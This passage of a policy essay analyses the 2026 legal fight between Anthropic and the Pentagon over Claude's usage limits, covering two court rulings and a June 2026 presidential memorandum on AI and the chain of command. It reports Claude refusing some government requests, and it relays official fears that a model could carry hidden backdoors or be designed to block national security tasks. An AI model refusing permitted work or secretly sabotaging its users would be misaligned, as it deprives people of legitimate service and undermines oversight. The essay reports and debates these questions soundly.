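The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations and that "unelected tech executives" should not have it. This resembles Peter Feaver's argument that civilians have a right to be wrong, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. According to WFMD, an American radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

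Officials also made the practical argument that commanders need to know their tools will work. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Having to call a supplier during a battle would still worry any commander, even if the supplier always said yes.

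Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI allows kinds of monitoring that "existing law was not written to address". The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. It said it had never objected to particular operations and that it accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

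The argument about weapons is a manufacturer's warning about its own product, and Anthropic is well placed to give it. But the argument should weaken as models improve, and the Pentagon can run its own tests. The surveillance argument is about what the law should forbid, and legislators have a better claim than a company to decide that. But Congress may take years to act. Until then, "all lawful uses" would include practices nobody had considered when the laws were written, and the executive branch would usually be the first to decide whether a use was lawful.

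Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto is weaker if other companies can do the work, as he told Amodei they could. A supplier can't block a job by declining it if a rival will accept. The charge would be stronger against a company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's.

Neither of Anthropic's limits clearly covers a president who closes a legislature. People could operate the weapons, and watching a few dozen politicians is not mass surveillance. The limits could still hinder a self-coup that relied on machines to replace reluctant soldiers or track opponents across the country.

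### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. The company won in California and has so far lost in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary order in March (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) and issued her main decision on 27 August. The relevant law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had denied it a fair process, and that officials had illegally punished it for criticising them. She also wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

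The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the ban under the other law while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. That law covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a system, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative site PJ Media.

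Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing national security tasks. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on what the company does, not why, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

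The rulings don't strictly contradict each other because they rest on different laws, but they give different impressions of whether Claude itself was refusing orders. Judge Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model in use. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models. PJ Media reports that the record before that court describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence.

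Both descriptions could be accurate. A company can train a model to decline certain requests before delivery and have no control over it afterwards. One known set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Removing the contractual ban on autonomous weapons would not by itself remove refusals that came from training, and a contract could still ban that use even if the model had not been trained to refuse it.

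The government also raised a concern similar to that of a secret loyalty. In a memorandum justifying the ban, Michael wrote that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". But in court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If so, the danger Michael described is a reason to inspect every supplier's models, and banning one company does little to reduce it.

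The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not extend the ban to the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a prediction.

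### The June 2026 memorandum

While the lawsuits continued, President Trump set out a general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the properly designated succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for making sure that AI use respects the Constitution and civil liberties.

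The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. This conflicts with part of Forethought's plan, which treats contract terms that a company could enforce against a president by technical means as a safeguard. The memorandum protects the government from a company that wants to control its weapons, but the government would need other protections against a president who misuses them.

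Critics have focused on who will check the government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the policy places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

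Of the four designs, the memorandum comes closest to the one in which AI obeys the lawful chain of command. An order to close Congress would not serve a "lawful objective", so on paper it would fall outside the definition. But the memorandum does not require AI systems to refuse such an order, and it does not say who would decide whether the order was lawful. The president is also at the top of the chain. The memorandum states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

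Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, should provide more detail. The January 2023 version sets requirements for autonomous weapons but does not ban any particular kind, according to Breaking Defense. The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update ensuring that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision, including less testing and less room for commanders and operators to use their own judgement. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

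In that update, "respect the chain of command" could mean that a weapon must reject orders from anyone without proper authority, which would help prevent a coup by a rogue officer. It could also mean that a weapon must never refuse a superior, which would help a president carry out a self-coup.
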